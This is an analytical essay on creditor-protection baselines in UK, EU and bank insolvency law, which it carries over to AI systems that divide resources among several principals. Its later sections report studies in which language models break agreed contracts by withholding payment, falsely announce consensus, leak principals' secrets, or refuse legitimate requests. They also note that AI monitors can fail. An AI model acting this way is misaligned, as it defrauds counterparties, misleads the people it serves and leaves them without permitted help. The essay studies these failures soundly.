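The relevant alternative need not be an insolvency. When the utility Thames Water proposed a plan, a group of its lower-ranking lenders argued that the relevant alternative was their own rival plan. According to Mondaq's *Not just another drop in the ocean*, this assumed that there was enough time to carry out the rival plan and that senior lenders would switch to it rather than risk special administration, the insolvency procedure for water companies. The judge thought special administration was more likely. The argument would have been irrelevant under the American test, because a rival plan, however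 likely, cannot raise the minimum that creditors must receive.

When a baseline depends on what people would do, they have a reason to make statements about what they would do. Petrofac, an energy services group, faced a rival plan from Saipem and Samsung, its partners in a disastrous refinery project in Thailand. An investor that had agreed to put new money into Petrofac wrote that it would accept no change that moved value from it to anyone else. The trial judge found that the new investors would walk away from the rival plan, and took liquidation as the alternative. The investor may well have meant what it wrote, but refusing every other deal also lowers the minimum that the test guarantees to creditors who would gain from one, so a judge has good reason to be suspicious of such statements.

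### Why "no worse off" is not enough

Part 26A has no equivalent of the absolute priority rule, so judges have had to decide who may share in the surplus. At first they let companies give almost nothing to creditors who would get nothing in the relevant alternative (those "out of the money"). Slaughter and May's *Restructuring plans where next* traces this approach to the 2021 case of the gym chain Virgin Active. It was overturned in three later appeals.

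The Court of Appeal (2024) heard the first one, which concerned the property group Adler. Adler wanted to sell its buildings gradually and repay six series of notes. The notes would have ranked equally in an insolvency, but the plan kept their different repayment dates, so holders of the last series would bear the loss if sales went badly. Suppose two series are owed $50m each and would each get $30m in an insolvency. If the plan's sales are expected to raise $100m, both series can expect full repayment. If the sales raise only $75m, the first series still gets its $50m, but the second gets $25m, which is less than it would get in an insolvency. The court held that the plan needed a good reason to depart from equal ranking and had none (South Square, *Court of Appeal Overturns Adler Restructuring Plan*).

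In *Kington S.À.R.L. & Ors v Thames Water Utilities Holdings Limited & Anor* (2025), the company argued before the Court of Appeal for a fixed rule that out-of-the-money creditors have no claim on the benefits of a plan because they are not the economic owners of the business. The court rejected the rule but upheld the plan, which was meant only to buy time for a full restructuring.

The third case, Petrofac, produced the fullest reasoning. Saipem and Samsung first argued that the plan failed the "no worse off" condition because Petrofac's collapse would remove a competitor and bring them about $340m in profits. Snowden and colleagues held that the comparison covers only the value of the rights that a plan changes or cancels. Those rights include a third party's guarantee if the plan cancels it, much as in Bernstein's reading of the American test in Quigley. The profits from Petrofac's collapse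 did not count, because Saipem and Samsung had no right to make it stop trading.

They won on their second argument, about the surplus. The company's valuer put the restructured group's shares at $1.5bn or more, while its assets would raise about $250m in a liquidation.

| Creditors | Recovery in liquidation | Recovery under the plan, low valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | 24.3–31.9% | 28.8% |
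| Samsung, on a claim of $92.8m | 6.9–9.3% | 10.2% |
| Shareholders suing over misleading statements | 0% | 1.9% |
| Most other unsecured creditors | 0% | 1.4% |

All the existing creditors together would get $329m for writing off almost $4bn. Investors who put in $350m, many of them existing secured lenders, would get shares worth about $1bn, plus notes for the part they lent.

Snowden and the other appeal judges held that the market price of new money is a cost of the restructuring, like a lawyer's bill. Anything above that price is part of the surplus, and the company has to justify who gets it. Petrofac had no expert evidence of the market price and had not tested the market properly. The investors had agreed their share in December 2024, based on a notional value of $351m for the whole company, and there was no evidence that anyone reconsidered that share when the valuer put the company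 at more than four times as much. The trial judge had thought the return reasonable for money going into a group close to collapse, but the investors would pay only if the plan went through, when nearly all the debt would be gone.

A rough calculation, not in the judgment, suggests how much was at stake. The investors were paying about $219m for shares and lending the rest. If they had bought at the valuer's price, about $1.28bn of shares would have been left for existing creditors, enough to cover the secured debt in full and pay unsecured creditors about 11 cents on the dollar. Investors in such a risky company would want a discount, so 11 cents is a ceiling, but it is far above 1.4 cents.

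The court also explained that secured lenders do not own the surplus, because a liquidation stops the business and destroys its going-concern value, which therefore belongs to nobody. To preserve that value free of other creditors' claims, lenders would ordinarily have to negotiate with those creditors. Cramdown is meant to stop unjustified vetoes and does not entitle the majority to take the surplus.

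This makes sense to me as an account of bargaining, but it gives a company little guidance on how much to offer. It may also cause delay. Petrofac's parent company went into administration in October 2025, after a major customer, the grid operator TenneT, cancelled work. That also suggests the investors had a point about the risk, though it doesn't show what a competitive price would have been.

### Waldorf and the meaning of a contribution

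Waldorf, a North Sea oil producer, tested the new approach twice. It owed about $94m in windfall tax to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, and $29.5m to Capricorn Energy. In August 2025 the High Court refused its first plan. Freshfields reports that Waldorf had not negotiated with these unsecured creditors or done enough to consider a fair division. Waldorf withdrew its appeal to the Supreme Court that December and proposed a new plan.

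The High Court's follow-up judgment, *Waldorf Production UK PLC, Re*, repeats the test Justice Hildyard had applied, that the benefits must be fairly allocated "having regard to the amounts contributed by each creditor class". That wording leaves open how to measure a contribution. Petrofac's unsecured creditors were giving up about $3bn of the $3.9bn in debts by face value, or 77 percent, but almost nothing measured by what those debts would have paid in a liquidation. The choice of baseline therefore matters again at the second stage, even after every creditor is assured of at least the minimum.

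Companies have started to produce figures for this stage. Grant Thornton's *Post-Petrofac* describes a report for the first plan heard after the ruling, which showed unsecured creditors contributing 4.1 percent of the value and receiving 14.4 percent of the benefits. The court approved that plan in July 2025.

Waldorf's second plan divided the proceeds of a sale to Harbour Energy. HMRC would get 14 percent of its claim, compared with 0.1 percent in an insolvency, but it objected. Harbour was buying the group partly for about $900m of past losses, which it could set against its own profits to pay less tax. Green (2026), in *Waldorf Production UK Plc, Re*, held that these losses were outside the "no worse off" condition because the plan did not change any of HMRC's rights connected with them. The losses could still affect whether the plan was fair, so Green reviewed the estimates of the plan's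 cost to the public purse.

| Assumptions | Effect of the plan on public finances |
|---|---|
| Without the plan, nobody buys the two subsidiaries with most of the tax losses | –$825m |
| Somebody buys them anyway | –$33.2m |
| As above, with an agreed correction for a lease | –$17.9m |
| As above, with tax relief on future losses 10% lower | +$3m |

HMRC accepted that a buyer would probably take the two subsidiaries in either case, which reduced the supposed loss by nearly $800m. Green concluded that the plan probably left the public finances better off, and approved it in May 2026.

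The two plans had cost more than $62m. The original bondholders, who were among the main supporters, stood to get only about $10m more than under the alternative. The buyer in effect contributed $30m towards the costs, but that still left more than $32m, which is a lot to spend on finding out whether a division is fair.

Burness Paull reports that a Scottish court also rejected HMRC's objections. HMRC has asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal, according to *Re Waldorf Production UK plc* (2026) by Milbank, the law firm that acted for the bondholders. Meanwhile, judges continue to impose plans on unwilling creditors. Chambers' *Poundstretcher Limited* (2026) describes a plan that bound six classes of a discount retailer's creditors that had rejected it.

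### The European Union's choice of baselines

Directive 2019/1023, the European Union's law on preventive restructuring, borrows the American name. Its "best-interest-of-creditors test" requires that no dissenting creditor be worse off under the plan than under the normal ranking of claims. Each member state chooses whether to apply that ranking to liquidation, either piecemeal or by sale as a going concern, or to the "next-best-alternative scenario" if the court does not confirm the plan. A court or other authority checks whether the plan meets the test only if somebody challenges it on that ground, whereas Buschman thought an American judge had to check even without a challenge.

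The Netherlands chose liquidation in bankruptcy as its baseline. Dutch law adds two protections that creditors can invoke if their class rejects the plan. Most of these creditors, except secured commercial lenders, must be able to take their liquidation amount in cash, which protects them from being paid in overvalued shares. Small businesses with unsecured trade claims must also be offered at least 20 percent of what they are owed, unless there is a compelling reason to offer less. This minimum can be calculated without estimating what a liquidation would pay. If the invented company's supplier were small enough to qualify, it would be entitled to $1.6m instead of $1m.

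German law compares the plan with what would happen without it. If the plan keeps the business going, the comparison must assume that it would also continue without the plan, unless a sale or other continuation is hopeless. The invented company would then have to use something like the $85m sale as its baseline, and could use the $60m break-up only if it showed that no buyer was likely.

The directive also sets a default rule for dividing the surplus, the European version of relative priority. A class that rejects the plan must be treated at least as well as other classes of its rank and better than any class below it. Suppose a plan for the invented company gives the bank $50m, the unsecured creditors $30m and the shareholders $20m. American absolute priority forbids this if the unsecured class rejects it. The European rule might allow it, but the directive does not specify how to compare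 creditors who recover 37.5 cents on the dollar with shareholders who keep $20m of a business that owed more than it was worth. Member states may instead require that the rejecting class be paid in full before any class below it receives anything. Germany and the Netherlands did so, with exceptions.

### Banks: act first, compensate later

A failing bank can lose its deposits in days, which leaves no time for a vote and a hearing. European law therefore lets a public authority take control in a procedure called resolution. The authority can cancel shares, write down debts and sell the bank over a weekend. The principle of "no creditor worse off" protects both creditors and shareholders. Afterwards, an independent valuer estimates what each creditor and shareholder would have received if the bank had entered ordinary insolvency proceedings on the day of the resolution. If L is that amount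 and R is what the person actually received, compensation is max(0, L − R). A bondholder who lost everything, but would have recovered €15 in an insolvency, gets €15 from a fund financed by the banking industry.

The valuer must ignore any extraordinary public support. Governments have often rescued large banks, so a bail-out may be the most realistic alternative, but counting it would make taxpayers compensate investors for a rescue that never happened.

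Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was the first major test. On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for large banks, wiped out about €4bn of Banco Popular's shares and subordinated debt and sold the bank to Banco Santander for €1. The accounting firm Deloitte had hurriedly valued the bank at between minus €8.2bn and plus €1.3bn, with a best estimate of minus €2bn.

A year later Deloitte produced the comparison with insolvency. It modelled liquidations lasting 18 months, three years and seven years, and found that the shareholders and subordinated creditors would have recovered nothing in any of them. In March 2020 the Board refused to compensate them. Investors argued that Deloitte was not independent because it had already worked for the Board, and that it should not have assumed a liquidation. The EU's General Court rejected both arguments in November 2023, more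 than six years after the investors lost their money.

The investors also challenged the resolution itself. The General Court upheld it in judgments issued in 2022. In June 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set aside one of those judgments on the procedural ground that investors should have sued the European Commission, whose endorsement gave the Board's decision legal force.

The result on compensation is plausible, since subordinated investors rank near the bottom and a bank's liquidation is usually very destructive. But that destructiveness also weakens the safeguard, because authorities use resolution when an ordinary insolvency would do great damage, and the greater that damage would be, the less compensation they have to pay.

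The United States has a similar procedure for financial companies whose failure would threaten the wider economy. Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can pay some creditors more than others of the same rank, as long as every creditor gets at least what they would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation. If the company contests the takeover, a court has 24 hours to review it, and the review does not cover what each creditor will receive.

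### How they compare with Chapter 7

| Baseline | Realism | Predictability | Scope for manipulation | Timing of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7 | Low if a buyer would keep the business open | Fixed scenario, disputed values | The company makes the estimate | Before |
| British relevant alternative | High in principle | Both scenario and values open to dispute | Parties can announce which deals they would refuse | Before |
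| German comparison | Fairly high | A presumption narrows the dispute | The company can argue that no buyer exists | Mostly before |
| Bank resolution | Low where a bail-out was likely | Fixed scenario, very uncertain values | The authority picks the date and the valuer | After |

A realistic baseline can hurt the weaker party. If the invented company's managers have run it so badly that refusing the plan would mean six months of drift, the supplier's floor falls to $400,000. The Chapter 7 baseline, by contrast, assumes that a competent trustee starts work at once. British courts can make up for a low floor by examining how the surplus is divided, but a lender cannot easily predict the result when it sets an interest rate.

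Checking after a rescue whether creditors were underpaid prevents holdouts from stopping the rescue, but it protects creditors only if someone can still compensate them. Banks' creditors can be paid from an industry fund, while an ordinary company may have nothing left by the time a court finds that it underpaid a creditor.

German law offers a partial solution. If a plan sets money aside for creditors who later prove that it left them worse off, the court must reject their request to block it. The plan that offered the 20 former landlords 5 cents on the dollar, when a liquidation would have paid 12.5, would leave each of them $75,000 short. A reserve of $1.5m would let the company carry on while another court decided whether the landlords were right.

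## Candidate baselines for an AI system that serves several principals

Insolvency law specifies what a court must compare a plan with, even if the comparison is hard to make. An AI system that divides something among several principals (the people or organisations it acts for) usually has no such rule. It might split a budget between departments, fit a meeting into several people's diaries, share out computer time, or draft terms between two companies that both use it. Any of these principals could ask whether they would have done better without the system, and the answer depends on what "without the system" means.

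Suppose three teams at one company have pooled their computers, and an AI system divides 100 machine hours a month among them. When each team ran its own computers, Team A had 40 hours, Team B had 20 and Team C had 10. The pool offers more because fewer machines sit idle. Last month one machine broke down, and the system gave Team A 30 hours, Team B 40 and Team C 20.

### What researchers ask such a system to do

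*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of problem a general form. A robot acts for N humans, has to learn what each of them wants, and then tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs, usually the sum. It could instead maximise the payoff of whoever does worst, but neither goal depends on what anyone had before.

Suppose an hour produces 1 unit of useful work for team A, 1.2 for B and 0.9 for C. A system that maximises total work gives B all 100 hours, which yields 120 units and leaves A and C with nothing. A system that does the most for the worst-off team gives them about 34, 28 and 38 hours, so A still gets less than the 40 it had alone. If every team must keep at least what it had alone, the most productive division is 40, 50 and 10 hours. That yields 109 units, 11 fewer than the company would get without this requirement.

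Principals may also mislead the robot about what they want. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's theorem, which implies that when a fixed rule chooses among three or more outcomes, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by acting strategically. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people have less reason to mislead a robot that learns from their real work, because they have to live with the results. In a vote with three voters and three options, a third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation when voters cared only about the robot's choice, but the share fell to a ninth when they cared equally about the direct results of their own choice.

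The same reasoning favours baselines based on past conduct. Team A can easily claim that it would have bought more computers by now, but would have trouble faking the invoices for the 40 hours it used to run.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyzes AI agents through the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty, and may not support an adverse party in a transaction connected with its work. Kolt notes that one agent can serve several "coprincipals", but then turns mainly to agents that appoint other agents. The duty of loyalty gives little guidance on how to divide the machine hours, since the system owes it to all three teams and any hour given to B is unavailable to A.

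Recent work on language models tends to rank the principals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the action a with the largest weighted sum Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), where Uᵢ is user i's payoff and someone outside the system sets the weights wᵢ. The system must also obey rules about privacy and authority, and it may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting one. *Harness-MU* (2026) also gives each user a fixed level of authority. A ranking settles whose instruction prevails, but it doesn't guarantee a junior user a minimum payoff. Yang and colleagues warn that they use their hierarchy for the test and don't recommend it, because ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce imbalances of power.

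Nash bargaining requires that each party get at least its outside option. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a model to propose payoffs for negotiating parties. In the last steps of generating a proposal, their method pushes it away from results below this minimum, and every proposal met the requirement. The proposals came within 1 percent of the ideal Nash result on artificial data, but reached only 54 and 89 percent of it on two collections of human negotiations.

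The method took the outside options as input, so its perfect score means only that no proposal fell below them. If those options are the teams' hours alone, (50, 30, 20) complies fully, even though B gets 10 fewer hours than last month. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit".

### Four baselines for the machine hours

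There are at least four plausible fallbacks for the teams. The first is what each team had before it joined the pool. The second is the last allocation, which people tend to treat as theirs. The third is a default split adopted by the company, such as equal shares. The fourth is what each team would have if the arrangement broke down today. The teams gave up their own computers when they joined the pool, so they would have no hours until they bought new ones.

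| Baseline | A | B | C | Hours left over | Result if the teams share those equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team alone | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | (50, 30, 20) |
| Last month | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | (33.3, 43.3, 23.3) |
| Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) |
| Breakdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) |

Changing the baseline from the hours each team had alone to last month's hours takes 16.7 hours from A and gives 13.3 to B and 3.3 to C, although the machines and the work are the same. Each division leaves every team above the baseline used to compute it, but leaves some team below the other baseline. Under (50, 30, 20), B gets less than it had last month, and under (33.3, 43.3, 23.3), A gets less than it had alone.

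The bottom two rows give the same result but differ greatly as floors. An equal-split floor uses up all the hours, so it permits only one division, while a breakdown floor permits any division, including one that gives everything to B.

If each team may choose its favourite baseline, A picks its 40 hours alone, B picks its 40 hours from last month, and C picks the equal split of 33.3 hours. These floors add up to 113.3 hours, so no allocation of 100 can meet them all. Only (40, 40, 20) satisfies both the hours-alone baseline and last month's baseline, which leaves the teams nothing to negotiate. It also gives C 13.3 hours less than the equal split.

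The company could treat the three demands as competing claims and guarantee each team its minimal right, the hours that would remain if the other two teams' demands were met in full. That gives A and B 26.7 hours each and C 20, leaving 26.7 hours in dispute. This floor is feasible but well below what any team wanted.

Teams can also manipulate each baseline in a different way. If last month's hours set the floor, a team has a reason to run pointless jobs in a quiet month to keep its entitlement. With equal shares, A could split into two teams. There would then be four teams with 25 hours each, and A's two halves would have 50 between them. With a breakdown baseline, a team that secretly kept its old computers would have a stronger fallback than the others.

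Using last month's allocation as the baseline also causes problems when the system does so repeatedly. Once the system adopts (33.3, 43.3, 23.3), next month's floors add up to all 100 hours, so no team can gain an hour unless another gives one up. If a machine fails and only 95 hours are available, the system cannot meet the floors. A company that uses this baseline therefore needs a rule for shrinking the floors when fewer hours are available, and the teams will probably disagree about that rule too.

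### What it means for the system to do nothing

A similar question arose in research on stopping robots from causing needless damage while pursuing a goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty, β × d(s; s′), from the robot's reward, where d measures how far the actual state s departs from a baseline state s′, and β sets the penalty's weight. The paper compares three choices of s′.

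The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began work. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so a robot penalized for making that state unreachable takes the sushi off the belt. A scheduling system could make a similar mistake. If B finishes a project and needs only 15 hours, a system that treats any drop below B's starting 40 hours as harm has a reason to keep 25 idle hours for B.

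The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the robot had never acted. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it breaks, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have broken without the robot, and letting it break brings the world closer to the baseline.

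For the teams, the inaction baseline resembles the hours each had alone. Suppose C has received 20 hours a month for years and has planned its work around them. Cutting C back to 10 would not leave it below this baseline. Unlike the penalty that rewarded the robot for breaking the vase, a floor does not reward the system for making that cut, but it does not prevent the cut either.

Krakovna and colleagues credit Turner and others with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the robot had behaved as it did until now and then skipped only its latest action. This baseline removes the robot's reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed harm. If the robot places an intact vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, by which time the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project the actual and baseline states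 forward, assuming no further action, and compare the results.

It is less clear what skipping an action means for a scheduler. If last month's timetable rolls over automatically, the baseline is (30, 40, 20). If the machines stand idle until somebody assigns them, it is (0, 0, 0). A software default, which an engineer may have picked for convenience, would then determine which of these two very different floors applies.

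A penalty also differs from a floor because a large enough gain can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this because a robot asked to make an omelette has to break eggs. In the example, moving an hour from A to B produces an extra 0.2 units of work. If the penalty is 0.1 units for each hour A falls short, the system still gives A nothing. The penalty has to exceed 0.2 to protect A and 0.3 to protect C.

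The way departures from the baseline are measured also matters. Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure that counts only losses, as a floor does. Turner and others count changes in both directions, so raising B from 20 hours to 30 could incur as large a penalty as cutting B to 10.

Later work has not settled which baseline to use. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction is not always safe and that undoing an earlier effect is sometimes desirable. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because a system that does nothing then incurs no penalty. That property is less attractive for a scheduler that leaves 100 hours unused when it does nothing.

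A newer approach uses the limits of what the user permitted as the baseline, instead of an imagined world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of runs. They occurred in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only for success would have missed these cases. Permission is easier to verify than a counterfactual, but it helps less when the principals disagree. For example, all three teams have authorised the system to allocate hours, but no team has authorised it to take away that team's own hours.

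### Whether language models respect a minimum

Yang and colleagues' meeting test closely resembles the situation of the three teams, because one system serves several people and must meet a condition for each. The model has to find a time when every required participant is free, and may need to ask for details that people have not volunteered. Of the 26 models they tested, GLM-5.3 did best at this task, succeeding in 80.1 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 69.4 percent and GPT-5.6-Sol in 68.5 percent.

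Missing information explains some of the failures. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2 percent of the time when participants disclosed their full availability, and 75 percent when they disclosed only part of it. An older model, Llama-3-70B, sometimes announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time was impossible. Being free at three o'clock is also a much simpler minimum than a baseline of machine hours, because the participant knows it and nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

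Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, asked three agents, each knowing only its own costs, to agree on who should do which of five tasks. The agents succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. This is little evidence about current systems, because the experiment used a small model and a strict message format, and Albayaydh and Zhao suspect a fault in the set-up. They also built a program that checks agents' messages before delivering them. Its published rules for bargaining cover turn order, deadlines and whether the shares add up, but not whether an offer would leave someone worse off than no deal.

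*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bargaining game in which the baseline is what each player owns at the start. Three players hold coloured chips that they value differently, and they take turns proposing trades. The paper compares 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 percent of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off, and the language models achieved up to 62 percent. The models made more generous offers than people did, and other copies of the same model usually accepted them.

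Each player can protect its starting position by refusing trades. But the game also sets any final loss to zero when it calculates payouts, a protection from bad trades that real principals would not have.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. One agent plays a customer and the other a caterer, and they negotiate a contract for several weeks of deliveries. If they fail to agree, both keep the money they started with. The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol in every combination, in six settings with different amounts of uncertainty about prices, spoilage and lost deliveries.

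The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 24 of those contracts, or 15.1 percent, were not expected to leave both sides better off than no deal, even if both kept their promises. These contracts were concentrated in the most uncertain settings. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, though a simple program could find such deals by starting with high demands and gradually lowering them. The agents knew their fallback exactly, so the difficulty was in judging what the contract was worth. None of their contracts included terms for a delivery that fell short.

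A contract can also satisfy both minimums and still fail because a party breaks it. Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner that kept to them. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived.

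This behaviour is less surprising given that the prompts told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or said they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

### Loyalty to one side

An agent that negotiates for one principal has to respect that principal's minimum and keep it private. Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on this in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. In one case, an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She wants the agent to reveal nothing about her position except the asking price. The buyer presses the agent for her lowest price. If the buyer would have paid $14,000, an agent that answers truthfully still gets the owner her minimum but probably loses her the other $2,000.

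The researchers ran 36 such cases under three different prompts and had two language models judge the results. A run counted as harmful if the agent leaked a secret, gave in to pressure or refused a legitimate request from its own principal. Nine models caused harm in less than 20 percent of runs, while three did so in 54 to 75 percent. Those three rarely leaked anything, but refused so much that they were of little use to the people they represented.

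| Share of runs | Nine better models, original cases | Nine better models, new cases | Three over-refusing models, original cases | Three over-refusing models, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked a secret | 12% | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Failed to protect a private limit | 2% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% | 9% | 67% | 82% |

Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, so the company has an interest in the subject. The judges are also language models, although three of them agreed perfectly on 60 clear-cut cases. Li and Shi tried a detailed prompt and further training, and found that reducing leaks tended to increase refusals.

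This trade-off could be harder to manage in a system that serves all three teams. To apply a floor based on what each team could do alone, the system needs C's figure, which is only 10 hours. If A learns that figure, it can press for a division that leaves C with barely more. But if the system keeps the figure secret, the other teams can't check that C's floor is genuine.

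## Whether the bankruptcy rule carries over to AI systems

The case for applying the best-interests test to AI systems starts with an analogy. A judge who confirms a bankruptcy plan binds creditors who never agreed to it, and in return Congress guarantees each of them at least what they would receive in a Chapter 7 liquidation. An AI system that divides something among several principals may also impose the result on people who did not agree to it, so it should guarantee each of them at least what they would have had without it.

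Nobody appears to have published this argument, so the analogy is this reference's own. Legal scholars have borrowed from other areas of law. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law can give AI systems worked-out solutions to copy, like a "coach", as well as penalise them, like an umpire. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's duty of loyalty as a guide to what developers should train for. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Boeglin co-wrote, criticises most training for teaching systems to follow company policies or satisfy individual users while doing little about conflicts between people's values.

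Most work on AI and bankruptcy applies AI to bankruptcy. In *The Corporate Restructuring Machine*, Eidenmüller and Mayer (2026) propose an AI platform on which a struggling company could negotiate with its creditors out of court. Creditors who refused a deal there could still rely on bankruptcy law, but most AI systems operate without a comparable law.

Suppose three clinics use an AI system to buy their supplies together. Buying alone, North would pay $100,000 a month, East $60,000 and South $40,000. Together they pay $170,000 instead of $200,000, and the system decides how to split the bill. A floor would mean that no clinic pays more than it would alone. Whether that floor would work depends on five things that bankruptcy law supplies or tries to supply.

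### A definite outcome without the system

A judge can use Chapter 7 to determine who would sell the company's assets and who would get paid first, but no statute defines what "without the system" means for the clinics. They might have bought separately, joined another buying group or jointly hired a purchasing manager.

Economic models often assume that a party can walk away without loss. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) requires that an agent expect at least zero from a contract, and meets the requirement by adding a "terminate" action that costs nothing and earns nothing. A party that can really leave on those terms has little need for a guaranteed minimum, but a clinic that has closed its purchasing office can't leave on those terms.

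The best reply is that the Chapter 7 liquidation is also an assumption. It gives the invented company's supplier a floor of $1m even if a competitor would have bought the whole business for $85m. The clinics could likewise write a baseline into their contract, such as the supplier's published price for the same goods in the same month. That price might differ from what a clinic would actually have paid, but everyone could look it up.

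The strength of that reply depends on how much the parties can foresee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare aligning AI with writing contracts that cannot cover every situation. Casey, in *A Structured-Renegotiation Theory of Corporate Bankruptcy*, explains bankruptcy law in similar terms. Financial distress involves too many parties and contingencies to write a rule for each case in advance, so when it arrives, the parties can hold each other up by refusing to cooperate unless they get better terms.

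A baseline is much easier to write than a complete contract, and three clinics that buy the same goods every month could probably agree on one. An agent that books a hotel in the morning and negotiates with strangers in the afternoon would need a new baseline for each task, and usually nobody will have written one. The bankruptcy rule therefore carries over best to standing arrangements in which known members make repeated decisions.

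### Somebody to check the estimate

Suppose the system's operator keeps a fifth of whatever the clinics save. The true saving of $30,000 earns the operator $6,000. If the system reports that the clinics would have paid $230,000 on their own, the saving looks like $60,000 and the fee doubles. A bankrupt company's adviser has a similar conflict of interest, but has to answer questions in front of a judge. In Yellow's case, those questions helped cut the adviser's estimate of new claims from 20 percent to 5 percent.

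The conflict may also be harder to see in an AI system. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a platform that adds standing instructions to whatever the user types, telling its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more.

Cross-examining the system itself would not be much use, because the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known failures of such systems. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors, but warns that they can fail in the same ways and could do wider damage if people have come to rely on them.

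Speed is another difficulty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) borrows from the jurist Roscoe Pound's 1910 call for a "speedy, cheap and efficient" way of applying the law, and argues that for AI agents the law must be applied at the time of each act. A judge can spend days on one company's bankruptcy plan, but nobody will hold a hearing over something as small as a box of syringes.

I think the contract should define the baseline as a published price, so that an ordinary spreadsheet calculates it instead of the model. A reviewer can then check the formula once and the figures from time to time. Where the system has to make a judgment, the reviewer can rerun it with different inputs, which is impossible with a human witness. Kolt makes a similar point about the experiments researchers can run on AI agents. A person named in the contract could hear the few remaining disputes and order refunds.

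The reviewer would also need evidence from outside the system. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different organisations, calls for records that let each principal verify what happened, who decided it and on what basis. Principals need these records because no one has authority over all of them to settle a conflict. But a record of the joint purchase would not show how separate purchases would have turned out, since they never took place.

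Some of that missing information may not be in any file. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes two clients who look identical in a system's input but need entirely different portfolios. No system could choose correctly for both from that input. If East's manager once agreed a private discount by telephone, neither the buying system nor an auditor using its records would discover it. East would need a way to submit its own evidence, and might still fail to prove the discount. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the economists' term "non-verifiability" for facts that the parties can observe but cannot prove in court.

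### A baseline that nobody can move

Bankruptcy law itself does not fully satisfy this condition. A debtor can sign contracts that lapse in a liquidation, and delay lowers the payout for everyone. The capacity of bankruptcy courts also affects the bargaining. In *Efficient Bankruptcy, Bargaining Power, and AI Innovation*, Lin studied a large increase in that capacity and found that creditors became more willing to accept out-of-court deals from moderately distressed firms. Less crowded courts made the firms' threat to file more credible.

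The law limits some of these moves by undoing them. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), which applies AI to Dutch insolvency law, describes a rule that lets the person administering a bankruptcy cancel a voluntary transaction that harmed the creditors if the debtor knew, or should have known, that it would. If the other party gave something in return, that party must have known too. To assess harm, a court compares what creditors recover with what they would have recovered without the transaction. The law presumes that the parties knew for certain transactions in the year before bankruptcy.

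A rule like this could deal with an operator that deliberately sabotaged the clinics' alternatives, but not with dependence, which can build up without anyone doing anything wrong. After two years with the system, the clinics may have let their purchasing staff go and lost their old discounts, so that buying alone would cost them $235,000 a month instead of $200,000. If the floor is based on their current alternatives, the system could charge them $230,000 for the same goods and still leave each clinic better off than if it left. Kolt notes that shutting down an AI agent can become costly or impractical once people use it for important work.

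The clinics could protect themselves by fixing the baseline when they join and adjusting it only for changes in published prices. They should depart here from the bankruptcy rule, which makes creditors bear any decline before the plan takes effect.

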